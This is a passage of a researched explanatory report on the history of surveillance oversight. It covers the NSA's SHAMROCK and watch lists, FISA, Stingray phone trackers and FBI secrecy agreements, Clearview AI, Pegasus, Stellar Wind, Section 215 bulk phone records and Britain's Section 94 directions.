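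Officials gave different accounts of what the lists achieved. Lew Allen, who became the NSA's director in August 1973, testified that the agency's work had prevented a major terrorist act in the United States and stopped some large drug shipments. Raymond Wannall of the FBI said that the names his bureau submitted had produced very little of use. Both may have been right, since the lists covered terrorism and drugs as well as protest movements. Suspected foreign influence was the reason for watching the movements, but the committee found no evidence of significant foreign support or control.

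The drug list is the clearest case of officials using a gap between two sets of rules. In 1970 the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs believed that dealers were phoning South America from a booth in Grand Central Station. It decided it could not legally tap public telephones, so it asked the NSA to monitor the international link. This gave the government access to calls from cities all over the country that passed through New York, rather than calls from a few booths. In 1972 the CIA took over part of the monitoring but withdrew within months, after its general counsel warned that the work might be illegal. The NSA continued until June 1973 and destroyed its records that summer.

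At least two attorneys general and two defense secretaries knew in general terms that the NSA was monitoring Americans, and none of them stopped it. The pressure to stop came from the courts. After *Keith*, judges began to require prosecutors to disclose any electronic surveillance of defendants. In 1973 this requirement led the government to drop its case against a group whose members were on a watch list, because it did not want to reveal how it had overheard them. The *Keith* ruling did not apply to the NSA, but a defence lawyer's question could still expose the agency. Allen suspended the reports soon after he arrived. On 1 October Attorney General Elliot Richardson told him that the lists were of questionable legality, and the NSA stopped accepting American names that autumn. The committee noted that no law prevented a president from restarting the practice.

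### Exposure

Congress played very little part in ending either programme. Snider, in *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, describes how little the legislature knew when he began work in early 1975. The Senate committees that funded the NSA each had one staff member cleared to see its information, and neither had heard of anything that raised concern. Former employees he interviewed complained about parking spaces. His first lead came that May, from the CIA's list of its own past misconduct. The NSA gave the Church Committee its first detailed information only in early September, after The New York Times had reported that the agency was eavesdropping on Americans.

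President Ford then tried to stop the committee from publishing what it had learned. His attorney general argued that naming the companies would harm national security. Snider had recommended leaving the names out, because the companies had acted out of patriotism, had received no payment and might refuse to help in future. The committee's chief counsel answered that the companies owed their customers privacy. The senators voted to publish, and Church read the report aloud on 6 November 1975. Customers sued the companies, as Snider had feared, but he later concluded that businesses kept working with intelligence agencies, under written agreements that lawyers had checked.

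| | SHAMROCK | Watch lists of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| First use | August 1945 | Early 1960s |
| First outside knowledge | June 1948 (a few legislators, in part); 1975 (the Church Committee and the press) | 1975 |
| First binding rule | October 1978 | October 1978 |
| First enforced remedy | None | 1973 (a dropped prosecution) |

The oversight gap around SHAMROCK continued after the programme ended. The Department of Justice considered whether to prosecute anyone over NSA and CIA surveillance but charged nobody. Antiwar activists sued over the interceptions, and in 1978 a federal appeals court accepted the government's claim that even confirming them would reveal state secrets.

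### Committees and a secret court

The permanent intelligence committees of 1976 and 1977 gave Congress a standing check on the NSA. The Senate's committee had power over intelligence budgets and reserved seats for members of the four older committees that had shared the work. Senators could serve on it for only eight years, so they would not grow too close to the agencies. The resolution that created the committee also let the full Senate vote on disputes like the one with Ford, if the committee wanted to publish a secret and the president objected.

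The committees could question the NSA, but they did not approve individual wiretaps. For that, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which President Carter signed in October 1978. It was contentious, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1978) carried dissenting views alongside its recommendation to pass the bill. As enacted, the law set out these steps:

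1. A federal officer swears to an application. It identifies the target, gives facts to show that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and explains how the agency will limit what it keeps about Americans.
2. A senior national security official certifies that the purpose is foreign intelligence and that normal investigation could not reasonably obtain it.
3. The attorney general approves the application.
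4. A judge of the new Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considers it in secret, hearing only the government. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the telephone or line in question. Lawful speech alone cannot make an American a foreign agent.
5. The judge issues an order, usually for up to 90 days, after which the government must apply again. A judge who refuses must give written reasons, and the government can appeal.

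An ordinary wiretap warrant requires probable cause of a crime. The 1978 statute set a lower bar as a concession to the agencies, and Powell had written in *Keith* that security cases might call for different standards. In an emergency, the attorney general could start a tap at once and apply within 24 hours. In return, officials who broke the rules faced prison, and Congress repealed the clause that had reserved the president's powers. Congress also declared the 1968 and 1978 statutes the only lawful ways to conduct such surveillance. The president nevertheless secretly bypassed the court after 2001. Bazan and Elsea (2006) discussed this in *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information*, soon after the press revealed it.

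### Wire, radio and place

The Act required a court order only for what it defined as "electronic surveillance". This included deliberately targeting a known American inside the United States, whether the message travelled by wire or radio, so a new program like MINARET would have needed a judge's order for each such person. When the agency had no such target, whether it needed an order depended on how the message travelled and where the agency intercepted it.

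| Call, with no known American in the US as the target | Intercepted from radio, including satellite links | Intercepted from a cable inside the US |
|---|---|---|
| Both people in the US | Order needed | Order needed |
| One in the US, one abroad | No order | Order needed |
| Both abroad | No order | No order |

The middle row mattered most to the NSA. In 1976 the Church Committee noted that most telephone calls, telegrams and telexes travelled at least partly through the air. The agency could pick up an international call from a satellite link without an order, even if one speaker was in Chicago. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988, and fibre gradually replaced satellites for most international traffic. The NSA needed an order to intercept the same call from a cable in New York, although neither the speakers nor the reason for listening had changed.

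Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in 2007 that the Act now gave court protection to foreigners abroad, which its drafters had never intended. He said an application for a single telephone number took about 200 hours of work. Email made the problem worse, because an agency watching a foreigner's account could not know in advance whether the next message would come from someone in the United States. McConnell's argument is strong against a rule that depends on the type of cable or antenna, but weaker as a history of what Congress intended. David Kris, a former Justice Department official, pointed out that undersea cables already carried a substantial share of international calls in the 1970s. He argued that Congress had knowingly left the NSA's radio interception for a later law, which it never passed.

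Critics of the Act objected to what it left out. The NSA could still collect Americans' international calls from satellites in bulk, provided it was not targeting a particular American in the country, and it could tap a cable abroad on the same terms. The Church Committee had compared such collection to a vacuum cleaner and had asked Congress to decide what the agency could do with the Americans' messages it picked up. The Act left most of those decisions to the agency's own rules, which the attorney general approved.

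Congress first addressed the agencies' complaint by temporarily letting them, in 2007, intercept the communications of foreigners abroad from cables inside the United States without individual court orders. In 2008 it replaced that law with a longer-lasting one under which the court approves general procedures each year. The 2008 law also closed one of the gaps critics had identified. Until then, Americans lost the Act's protection when they left the country, so the NSA needed only the attorney general's approval to target an American's calls in Paris.

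## What happens when a vendor sells a surveillance tool before courts know it exists?

The wiretap laws of 1968 and 1978 required judges to approve most electronic eavesdropping in advance, but that approval is a weak check if the judge does not know what the police plan to use. From 2007, Baltimore's police tracked phones with a device that they did not explain to the judges who signed their orders. No judge there excluded evidence because of the device until August 2015. Clearview AI and NSO Group found their first users through free trials and export licences, with even less involvement from courts.

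### How a phone tracker works

A cell-site simulator is a portable transmitter that imitates a phone mast. Many people call it a Stingray, after a model that the American defence contractor Harris Corporation first developed for soldiers and spies. A switched-on phone keeps searching for nearby masts, even between calls. Mayer (2018) told Congress that simulators exploit omissions and mistakes in how phones and masts establish trust. The phone selects the simulator as the best mast in the area and sends it the identifying number it would send to a real one.

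*State of Maryland v. Kerron Andrews* (Leahy, 2016), an appeal court opinion, describes a typical search. In May 2014 Baltimore police were looking for Andrews, whom they suspected of shooting three people. They got his phone number from an informant, and his phone company sent them coordinates accurate to between 200 and 1,600 metres. These led officers to a group of 30 to 35 apartments. Detective John Haley then entered the phone's serial number into a Hailstorm, a newer Harris model. When the phone responded, a display like a clock face showed the signal's direction and a number for its strength. Haley could not capture a phone during a call, but as soon as the call ended he could locate the phone through a wall, even in someone's pocket. He traced the signal to one home, where officers found Andrews on the couch.

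The simulator can pick out the target phone only after the phones around it have identified themselves, so bystanders' phones connect too and may temporarily lose service. When police do not know a suspect's number, they can use the simulator in several places the suspect goes and look for the number that appears each time, which collects data from more bystanders. EFF, a digital rights group, calls this dragnet surveillance. The term fits the number of people affected, though police usually get only an identifying number from each. The Department of Justice forbids its agents to collect calls, texts or other content with the devices, but some models can be configured to do so.

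### What police promised the FBI

Harris needed authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission to sell its transmitters. One condition was that state and local police coordinate with the FBI before buying them, and the FBI made police sign a non-disclosure agreement first. CEHRP, a privacy group, lists 28 such agreements, which police and prosecutors signed between July 2011 and November 2014. San Francisco's police signed theirs in February 2013, but the public did not see it until May 2022.

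The FBI's *Acquisition of Wireless Collection Equipment/Technology and Non-Disclosure Obligations* (2012) is its agreement with the sheriff's office of Erie County, New York. The office promised to:

- tell neither the public nor other agencies that it had the device;
- keep information about the device out of warrant applications, evidence shared with the defence, and testimony, unless the FBI agreed in writing;
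- alert the FBI immediately to any court order or public records request that might expose the device, so that the FBI could intervene;
- seek to have a case dismissed, if the FBI asked, rather than reveal how the device worked.

Police could still use evidence the device led them to, such as a gun found in an apartment, but they could not tell a jury how they had found the apartment. The manufacturer, Harris, also required secrecy. Mocek's (2014) records request, *Nondisclosure agreements with Harris Corp and FBI (Gwinnett County Police)*, quotes a Georgia district attorney who said that a contract with Harris barred him from revealing the device even in court.

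The FBI's reason for secrecy was that suspects who knew about the device would take countermeasures. It warned that disclosure could endanger officers and leave the technology "essentially useless" for future investigations. This is a serious concern, since a fugitive can switch off a phone, and police also use the device to find people at risk. According to KSL's *FBI lets suspects go to protect 'Stingray' secrets*, Erie County had used it to find a suicidal person and four missing people, one an 87-year-old with dementia. But the prediction was too pessimistic, because newspapers described the device in 2011 and federal agents were still using it in 2020 and 2021. The FBI's concern also does not explain why police could not tell a judge in private, as the government does in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

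Some police forces kept the tool secret by obscuring how they got their evidence. In a 2009 email that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) later obtained, a police sergeant in Sarasota, Florida, wrote that officers credited "a confidential source" for a suspect's location, and that the US Marshals had asked them to hide the method. MuckRock's *Full disclosure at last* describes court filings that placed someone in a particular building without explaining how the police knew.

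Others gave up evidence or convictions. In Tallahassee, a judge ordered police to show the device to the defence in the case of a man accused of armed robbery. He had faced at least four years in prison, but after the order prosecutors offered him six months' probation. In November 2014 a Baltimore judge threatened Haley with contempt for refusing to say how he had found a phone. Haley cited the non-disclosure agreement, and the judge replied that Haley had no such agreement with the court. Prosecutors withdrew the phone and a gun from the case.

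The FBI said in May 2015 that its agreements did not stop officers from telling a court that they had used the device. That statement is hard to reconcile with the Erie agreement, which explicitly covers warrant applications and testimony. Patrick NeMoyer, the state judge who ordered the agreement's release, read it as an instruction to conceal the device's existence from the public.

### Why judges signed the orders

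Baltimore's police did ask judges for permission, but under a law written for a much simpler device, the pen register, which records the numbers a phone dials. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that police need no warrant to use one, because callers already share those numbers with the phone company. Maryland still required a court order, but an officer only had to certify that the information was relevant to an investigation.

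Police and prosecutors adapted the pen register form in 2007 and used it until late 2014. In it, they mentioned a "Cellular Tracking Device" and asked for permission to send a signal to the phone. But they also wrote that police would learn the suspect's location from the numbers dialled to and from the phone, which is not how a simulator works. A judge could easily have assumed that the phone company would do the tracking. Detectives testified that no judge had ever refused the form or expressed reservations. Haley said he would have answered a judge's questions, but a judge who had never heard of the device had little reason to ask any.

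Andrews's lawyers had trouble finding out too. In November 2014 they asked how the police had located him, and in January prosecutors replied that they had no information about the method. A prosecutor mentioned a Stingray in an email that May. EFF believes the police had not told her either.

In August 2015 the trial judge excluded the gun that officers had found in the couch. The appeal court agreed in March 2016, ruling that police needed a warrant to use a simulator. Leahy wrote that such a secrecy agreement "obstructs the court's ability to make the necessary constitutional appraisal". Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Andrews sued the police department, according to the Campbell Law Observer's *Cell Site Simulators Meet the Fourth Amendment*.

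Maryland's highest court was more forgiving the following year. Detectives investigating the murder of Ina Jenkins, a homeless woman, had used a simulator to locate a phone she had used. The search led them to the apartment of Robert Copes, where they found her blood. McDonald (2017), in *State of Maryland v. Robert L. Copes, Jr*, held for a divided court that the evidence could be used because the detectives had acted in good faith, following an established procedure that prosecutors and police lawyers had approved. The result is easy to defend in a murder case, but it let the police benefit from a procedure that had gone unchallenged largely because judges did not understand it.

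### Exposure and new rules

Federal agencies had cell-site simulators by 1995. That year a magistrate judge in California denied a government request to use an earlier, related device called a digital analyzer and published the reasons, but the ruling attracted little attention. Simulators became widely known through the case of Daniel Rigmaiden, whom the government accused of filing fraudulent tax returns. From jail, he searched documents to work out how agents had traced his laptop's wireless card to his apartment. In 2011 the head of the FBI's tracking unit defended the device in an affidavit without naming the model, and The Wall Street Journal reported on the case. Rigmaiden's judge refused to exclude the evidence in 2013, but by then he had given journalists and defence lawyers enough information to look for other cases.

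Maryland began requiring probable cause for tracking phones in October 2014, and Washington State passed a law requiring a warrant to use simulators in 2015. On 3 September 2015 the Department of Justice told its agents to get a warrant, except in emergencies and a few other rare situations. They also had to tell the judge that bystanders' phones would respond and might lose service. When looking for a known phone, they had to delete all the data once they found the phone, and at least once a day. The policy applied when federal agents helped local police, but not when police worked on their own. It was an internal rule, so it gave defendants no rights in court.

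A week before the policy came out, Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agents used a simulator in New York. They had a warrant for phone company records, which narrowed their search to a neighbourhood. A technician then used the simulator to find the right building and walked its hallways until the signal was strongest outside Raymond Lambis's door. In July 2016, Judge Pauley (2016) excluded the drugs agents found inside, in *United States v. Lambis*. ABA Journal's *Federal judge tosses drug evidence because DEA didn't get warrant for StingRay* reported that he appeared to be the first federal judge to require a warrant for a simulator. Pauley found no deliberate misconduct, and he thought the DEA could have got a warrant if it had asked.

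Pauley relied on a 2001 Supreme Court ruling about a thermal camera. It held that police need a warrant to use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could otherwise learn only by going inside. This rule is useful against first users because it applies when the police have a tool the public doesn't, but it may protect people less as the tool becomes common. Other courts were less strict. In November 2016, a federal appeals court in Chicago let an arrest stand because police already had good cause to arrest the man, however they found him.

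| | Federal agents | Baltimore police |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 1995 or earlier | 2007 |
| First outside knowledge | 1995 (one magistrate); 2011 (the press) | November 2014 (a court hearing) |
| First binding rule | September 2015 (department policy) | October 2014 (state law) |
| First enforced remedy | July 2016 (evidence excluded) | November 2014 (evidence withdrawn) |

The early adopter period therefore lasted about seven years in Baltimore and about twenty for federal agents. A Baltimore detective testified in 2015 that his department had used the devices 4,300 times.

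Congress counted the federal devices only after courts had begun to act. The House Oversight Committee's *Bipartisan Committee Staff Report* (2016) found that the Justice Department had 310 cell-site simulators and the Department of Homeland Security had 124, and that the two had spent more than $95 million on the technology between 2010 and 2014. Many state and local police still used pen register orders. The committee recommended a national law and wanted to replace the secrecy agreements with ones that required candour with courts. It also took credit for the departments' new warrant policies, though journalists and defence lawyers had been pressing the departments for years.

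A warrant policy still depends on agents following it. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security published *Secret Service and ICE Did Not Always Adhere to Statute and Policies*, an audit of the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that made six recommendations. The Record's *Secret Service, ICE carried out illegal stingray surveillance, government watchdog says* reported that agents had failed to get required court orders. This happened mainly in emergencies, when agents may skip the warrant but must still apply for a pen register order.

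### Clearview AI's free trials

Harris sold to police departments, so at least their chiefs knew what they had bought. Clearview AI, a New York company, also offered its product directly to individual officers. It had copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites, and its software searched them for matches to a picture of a stranger's face. Officers could sign up for a free trial with a work email address, and the company encouraged them to invite colleagues and run as many searches as they liked.

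The New York Times revealed Clearview's methods in January 2020, when the company said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using its software in the previous year. In April 2021, BuzzFeed News reported from leaked data that people at 1,803 public bodies, most of them police forces, had run nearly 340,000 searches by February 2020, and that many of their superiors did not know. In June 2021, the Government Accountability Office found that 13 of 14 federal agencies that used outside facial recognition systems did not track which ones their staff used. One agency first told the auditors that its employees used none, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

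Free trials weakened oversight inside police departments as well as outside them. A city council cannot question a police chief about software the chief has never heard of, and a free trial leaves no contract or invoice for an auditor to find. The argument for the tool is that it sometimes worked very well. Indiana's state police used it to identify a gunman within 20 minutes. He had no driving licence or adult criminal record, but his face appeared in a video on social media.

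New Jersey's attorney general told the state's prosecutors to stop using Clearview within a week of the Times article. In February 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. That June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the federal police, who had at first denied using Clearview, had broken the law by using it. The ACLU sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, and in a May 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop giving trials to officers without their employers' approval, which it had done for about four years.

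Clearview itself was more successful at resisting penalties. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview said it had no business in the European Union and was not subject to EU rules. The Dutch regulator complained that earlier fines had not changed the company's behaviour. Sweden's police received a much smaller fine, but they had to obey their regulator.

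### Pegasus and the export licence

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, is spyware that gives its operator access to almost everything on a phone, including encrypted messages, the microphone and the camera. Some versions can infect a phone without the victim clicking a link or doing anything else. NSO sells only to governments, and Israel's defence ministry must license each export. The licence was the main check before a sale. It let officials refuse a buyer, but it did not give any court or regulator information about whom the buyer then spied on.

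Israel also had its own interests in deciding who could buy. Mexico became an early customer in 2011. Outsiders first documented a Pegasus attack in August 2016, when Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. NSO has argued that its software helps governments catch terrorists and child abusers, and that the company investigates misuse and cuts off customers responsible for it. It has done so in some cases, but only after the spying.

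The European Parliament opened an inquiry in March 2022, after journalists reported many more attacks. NSO told the inquiry committee that it had sold to 14 EU countries and had ended its contracts with two. The committee's report of May 2023 concluded that the governments of Hungary and Poland had used spyware against journalists, opponents and critics, and it found serious failings in Greece and Spain. Several governments refused to give the committee useful answers, citing national security. Prior approval by a judge did not prevent abuse in Poland, where some judges said the surveillance requests they approved never mentioned Pegasus. The Parliament asked member states to meet conditions on law, oversight and past abuses before using spyware again, but it could not compel them.

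Courts made firmer findings about particular attacks. In 2021 the president of England's Family Division found it more likely than not that agents of Dubai's ruler had hacked six phones belonging to his former wife, Princess Haya, and people around her, including two of her lawyers. The ruler denied it.

WhatsApp sued NSO in California in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 devices. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it served, but an appeals court rejected this in 2021. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and state hacking laws. She also penalised it for withholding evidence, including usable source code. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025, fourteen years after the sale to Mexico. That October Hamilton reduced the punitive part of the award to about $4 million, but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users again.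 NSO had warned that such an order could put it out of business.

### Local approval laws

Since 2016, more than twenty American cities and counties have required police to get approval from elected officials before acquiring or using surveillance technology. The police usually have to publish a policy on how they will use each tool, answer questions at a public meeting and report every year. These laws address what went wrong with Stingrays and Clearview by making sure a council learns about a tool before officers can use it.

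Such a law can stop a purchase that skips a required step. Since 2016, California has required most local agencies to adopt a policy on cell-site simulators at a public meeting. In 2020, Vallejo's city council approved buying one but left the police to write the policy. A privacy group sued, and a judge tentatively ruled that the city could not use the device until the council had voted on a policy in public. The dispute took months, compared with seven years in Baltimore.

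The laws have worked less well when a council already wants the technology or the police can ask another department to use it for them. San Diego's privacy board advised against a network of streetlight cameras and number plate readers in 2023, but the council approved it anyway. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that after San Francisco and Austin restricted facial recognition, their police asked officers elsewhere to run searches for them. New York City's law requires its police to publish policies but not to obtain approval. The city's inspector general for the police found in 2022 that many of these policies were too general to reveal much about particular tools.

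These individual cases show more about what councils and the public learned than about whether police used surveillance less. Police also object that the approval process is slow. San Diego had to review hundreds of existing technologies, and in 2024 it loosened its law partly to clear the backlog. That March, San Francisco voters passed a measure that lets police try out a new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy for approval.

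## Why did overseers who knew about bulk data collection fail to check it?

In bulk data collection, an agency gathers records about whole populations and searches them later. Overseers usually knew something about it, unlike the judges in Baltimore who approved phone tracking without knowing what the police were using. Four members of Congress heard about the American programme within weeks of its start, and a judge heard within months. In Britain, independent commissioners inspected similar databases for years. The collection continued largely unchecked because the overseers heard only the agencies' arguments, the agencies kept their reading of the law secret, and legislators with doubts could not take advice or speak openly.

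### Stellar Wind

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, whether the agency could do more against terrorism. Hayden said it could do nothing more within its existing powers, and set out what it might do with greater ones. His answer became the basis for a programme codenamed Stellar Wind, which President Bush authorised that October. The NSA could now intercept calls and emails into and out of the United States without a court order if it reasonably believed that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. It also began bulk collection of phone and internet metadata, which shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

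Bush personally decided which officials outside day-to-day operations could know about Stellar Wind. The Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes the effect on legal review. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel tells the government what the law permits, and its lawyers normally check one another's opinions. Until May 2003 only one of them, John Yoo, knew about the programme; even his supervisor did not. Yoo wrote his first opinion on it after it had begun, and argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 could not restrict a president who was protecting national security. His opinion did not mention a clause in the Act that allowed warrantless surveillance for the first 15 days of a declared war, which suggests that Congress meant the Act to apply in wartime. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the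 programme as lawful on the day he first heard of it.

Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days, each time relying on a memorandum about the terrorist threat. Officials called these documents the "scary memos". The analysts who wrote the early ones did not know what they were for. Later analysts did, and understood that reporting a serious threat would probably lead to a renewal.

On 25 October 2001, Hayden and White House officials briefed the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. They and their colleagues gave 17 such briefings before the press exposed part of the programme in December 2005. The presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court also knew from January 2002, but the administration did not ask the judge to approve anything.

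### The dispute of March 2004

After Yoo left, other Justice Department lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, concluded that his opinions did not accurately describe some of the NSA's activities. In March 2004 Ashcroft fell seriously ill, and James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify those activities.

On 10 March the White House summoned the Gang of Eight, without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later said that the legislators had agreed the programme should continue. Three of them, Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, disputed this. That evening Gonzales and the president's chief of staff went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Ashcroft told them his legal concerns and indicated that Comey was in charge. Bush renewed the programme the next day anyway, and Gonzales certified it instead.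 Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, prepared to resign, and within a week Bush agreed to change or end the activities they objected to.

Documents declassified years later show that the main one was the bulk collection of internet metadata. It soon resumed on a new legal basis. The surveillance court approved it later in 2004, and it continued until 2011, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT*.

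The first serious check on Stellar Wind came from inside the executive branch, two and a half years after the programme began. It depended on a change of staff and on several senior officials being willing to resign. The Inspectors General concluded that the White House's limits on access had until then kept the Justice Department from doing its work properly.

### Phone records under Section 215

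The collection of phone records came under the surveillance court's authority in May 2006. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, let the FBI obtain business records with the court's approval. Congress had just amended it to require reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an investigation. The government asked the court to make phone companies send the NSA the details of nearly all their customers' calls every day. It admitted that most of these calls had nothing to do with terrorism, but argued that all the records were relevant because its method of finding terrorists worked only on a complete set.

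An NSA analyst began with a "seed", a phone number that a designated official had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The database returned every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second) and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third). If each number had 75 new contacts, one seed would lead to 75 numbers at the first hop, 5,625 at the second and about 422,000 at the third.

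Judge Malcolm Howard approved the request in a ten-page order that set rules for handling the records but did not explain why the collection was legal. The court renewed the order about every 90 days. The NSA kept receiving the same records as before, without a break.

### What the court learned in 2009

In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers learned that the NSA had been breaking the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's rules every day since the court's first order. The NSA automatically compared incoming call records with an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested analysts. It had built the list during Stellar Wind, before the court had set any rules. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the required standard of suspicion (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009).

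The NSA said it had thought the rules covered only records already "archived" in its database. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this "strains credulity". He also learned that 31 analysts had searched the records without realising it, and that two others had used 280 foreign numbers that nobody had checked. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the court that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

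The Department of Justice (2009) admitted that the NSA had described the alert list to the court inaccurately, but asked Walton to leave his order in place. He did, because officials had repeatedly sworn that the records were vital to national security. But in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's next order, Walton wrote that the NSA had "frequently and systemically violated" the rules, so for six months he made it seek the court's permission for each number it wanted to search.

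This was the programme's first outside penalty. Walton could impose it only because the government had reported its own violations. For more than two years, the officials responsible had not understood their system well enough to report them.

### Why knowing was not enough

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes several points that the government's 2006 application left out and that an opposing lawyer would probably have raised. Section 215 let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records. It contained nothing about ordering companies to hand over records they had not yet created. A separate privacy law barred phone companies from giving customers' records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include Section 215 orders. The government raised this last problem with the court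 only in late 2008, and the court ruled in the government's favour.

The court has its own legal staff, who look for weaknesses in an application but do not argue against it. Former judges told the board they were comfortable hearing only the government's side when it wanted to watch a particular person, but that opposing arguments would have greatly helped them judge entire new programmes. Hearing opposing arguments might not have changed the result. In December 2013 Judge Pauley, who later excluded the DEA's evidence in the Lambis case, heard both sides and found the phone records programme lawful.

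The legal interpretation was itself secret. Nobody reading Section 215 would have guessed that it covered almost every call in the country, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote no opinion explaining why it did until August 2013. The court published that opinion in September with its *BR 13-109 Order* (2013). Voters and most of their representatives therefore could not object to the law as the government was applying it.

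Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, and the government later argued that these extensions endorsed the programme. But only members of the intelligence and judiciary committees could read the court's order. Other members could see a five-page summary, with no legal analysis, in a secure room where they had to leave their notes behind. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not share even that summary with the rest of the House. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board rejected the argument that legislators could adopt an interpretation they were not allowed to read.

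Legislators who knew the details had trouble using them. In July 2003 Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said in a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate Stellar Wind without consulting his staff. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned colleagues that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the PATRIOT Act, but he could not tell the public what he meant. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, in open session whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was wrong, and Clapper admitted it after the programme became public.

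The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, so Wyden could have disclosed the bulk collection on the Senate floor. But he would have risked his committee seat and, if the agencies were right about the programme's value, a useful source of intelligence. Others did not want to disclose anything, and the leaders of both intelligence committees defended the phone records programme after it became public. Hayden recalled that no member at any Stellar Wind briefing suggested that the NSA should stop.

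### Snowden, the board and the appeal court

USA Today reported in May 2006 that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records, but the government did not confirm it. On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published one of the surveillance court's orders, obtained from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The government then declassified much of the programme's history.

The task of assessing it went largely to a body that had barely begun to work. In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks had proposed a board to protect civil liberties in counterterrorism. The first version sat inside the White House. Congress made it independent in 2007, but it then had no members at all from January 2008 until August 2012. Its chairman took office a week before the first Guardian article. (It lost its quorum again in January 2025.)

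In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that the phone records programme had "shown minimal value". Even with access to classified files, the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Three of the five members also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The other two, both former Justice Department officials, disagreed and thought their colleagues undervalued the records.

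That July, the board's second report found another large-scale surveillance programme valuable and mostly lawful. Under a 2008 law, that programme lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies. The board counted about thirty cases in which information from the programme first alerted the government to a terrorist or a plot.

On 7 May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit agreed with the majority about Section 215. Judge Gerard Lynch called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted", The Intercept (2015) reported. The court did not decide whether the programme was constitutional, and did not order it to stop. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* (2015) shows that Congress was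 already debating whether to renew it, limit it or let it lapse. President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June, and the NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk that November, fourteen years after it had started.

### Britain's secret directions

Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 allowed British ministers to give telecommunications companies "directions of a general character" in the interests of national security. When Parliament passed the Act, Britain had no internet service or commercial mobile network, and the companies kept little more than billing records. From March 1998, according to the campaign group Privacy International, the government used section 94 to obtain bulk communications data, meaning the who, when, where and how of people's calls and internet use. Foreign secretaries gave the directions on behalf of GCHQ, and from 2005 home secretaries did the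 same for MI5, the domestic security service. The agencies also gathered bulk personal datasets, such as passport, travel and financial records, mostly about people of no interest to them.

More officials oversaw these databases than had overseen Stellar Wind, but none oversaw all of the work. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016) describes this oversight. Parliament's intelligence committee knew about the directions. The Home Office discussed them in 2004 with Sir Swinton Thomas, the commissioner for interception, who believed that merely storing the data did not affect anyone's right to privacy. He and his successors reviewed how staff got permission to search the data, but not whether ministers should have demanded it. A second commissioner took a wider view but did not do a detailed audit.

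Officials knew that the public did not know about the bulk collection. In 2010 an internal policy rated MI5's bulk financial data a high "corporate risk", because people did not expect the service to hold it and the press would probably react badly. Governments did not explain Section 94 to Parliament despite several chances, including in 2000, when Parliament rewrote much of surveillance law. They admitted to the personal datasets in March 2015 and to the communications data that November.

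### Why avowal changed the ruling

In June 2015 Privacy International brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for complaints about the intelligence agencies. In October 2016 the judges ruled that Section 94 authorised the collection under domestic law, because its wording was broad enough and later statutes had preserved the section.

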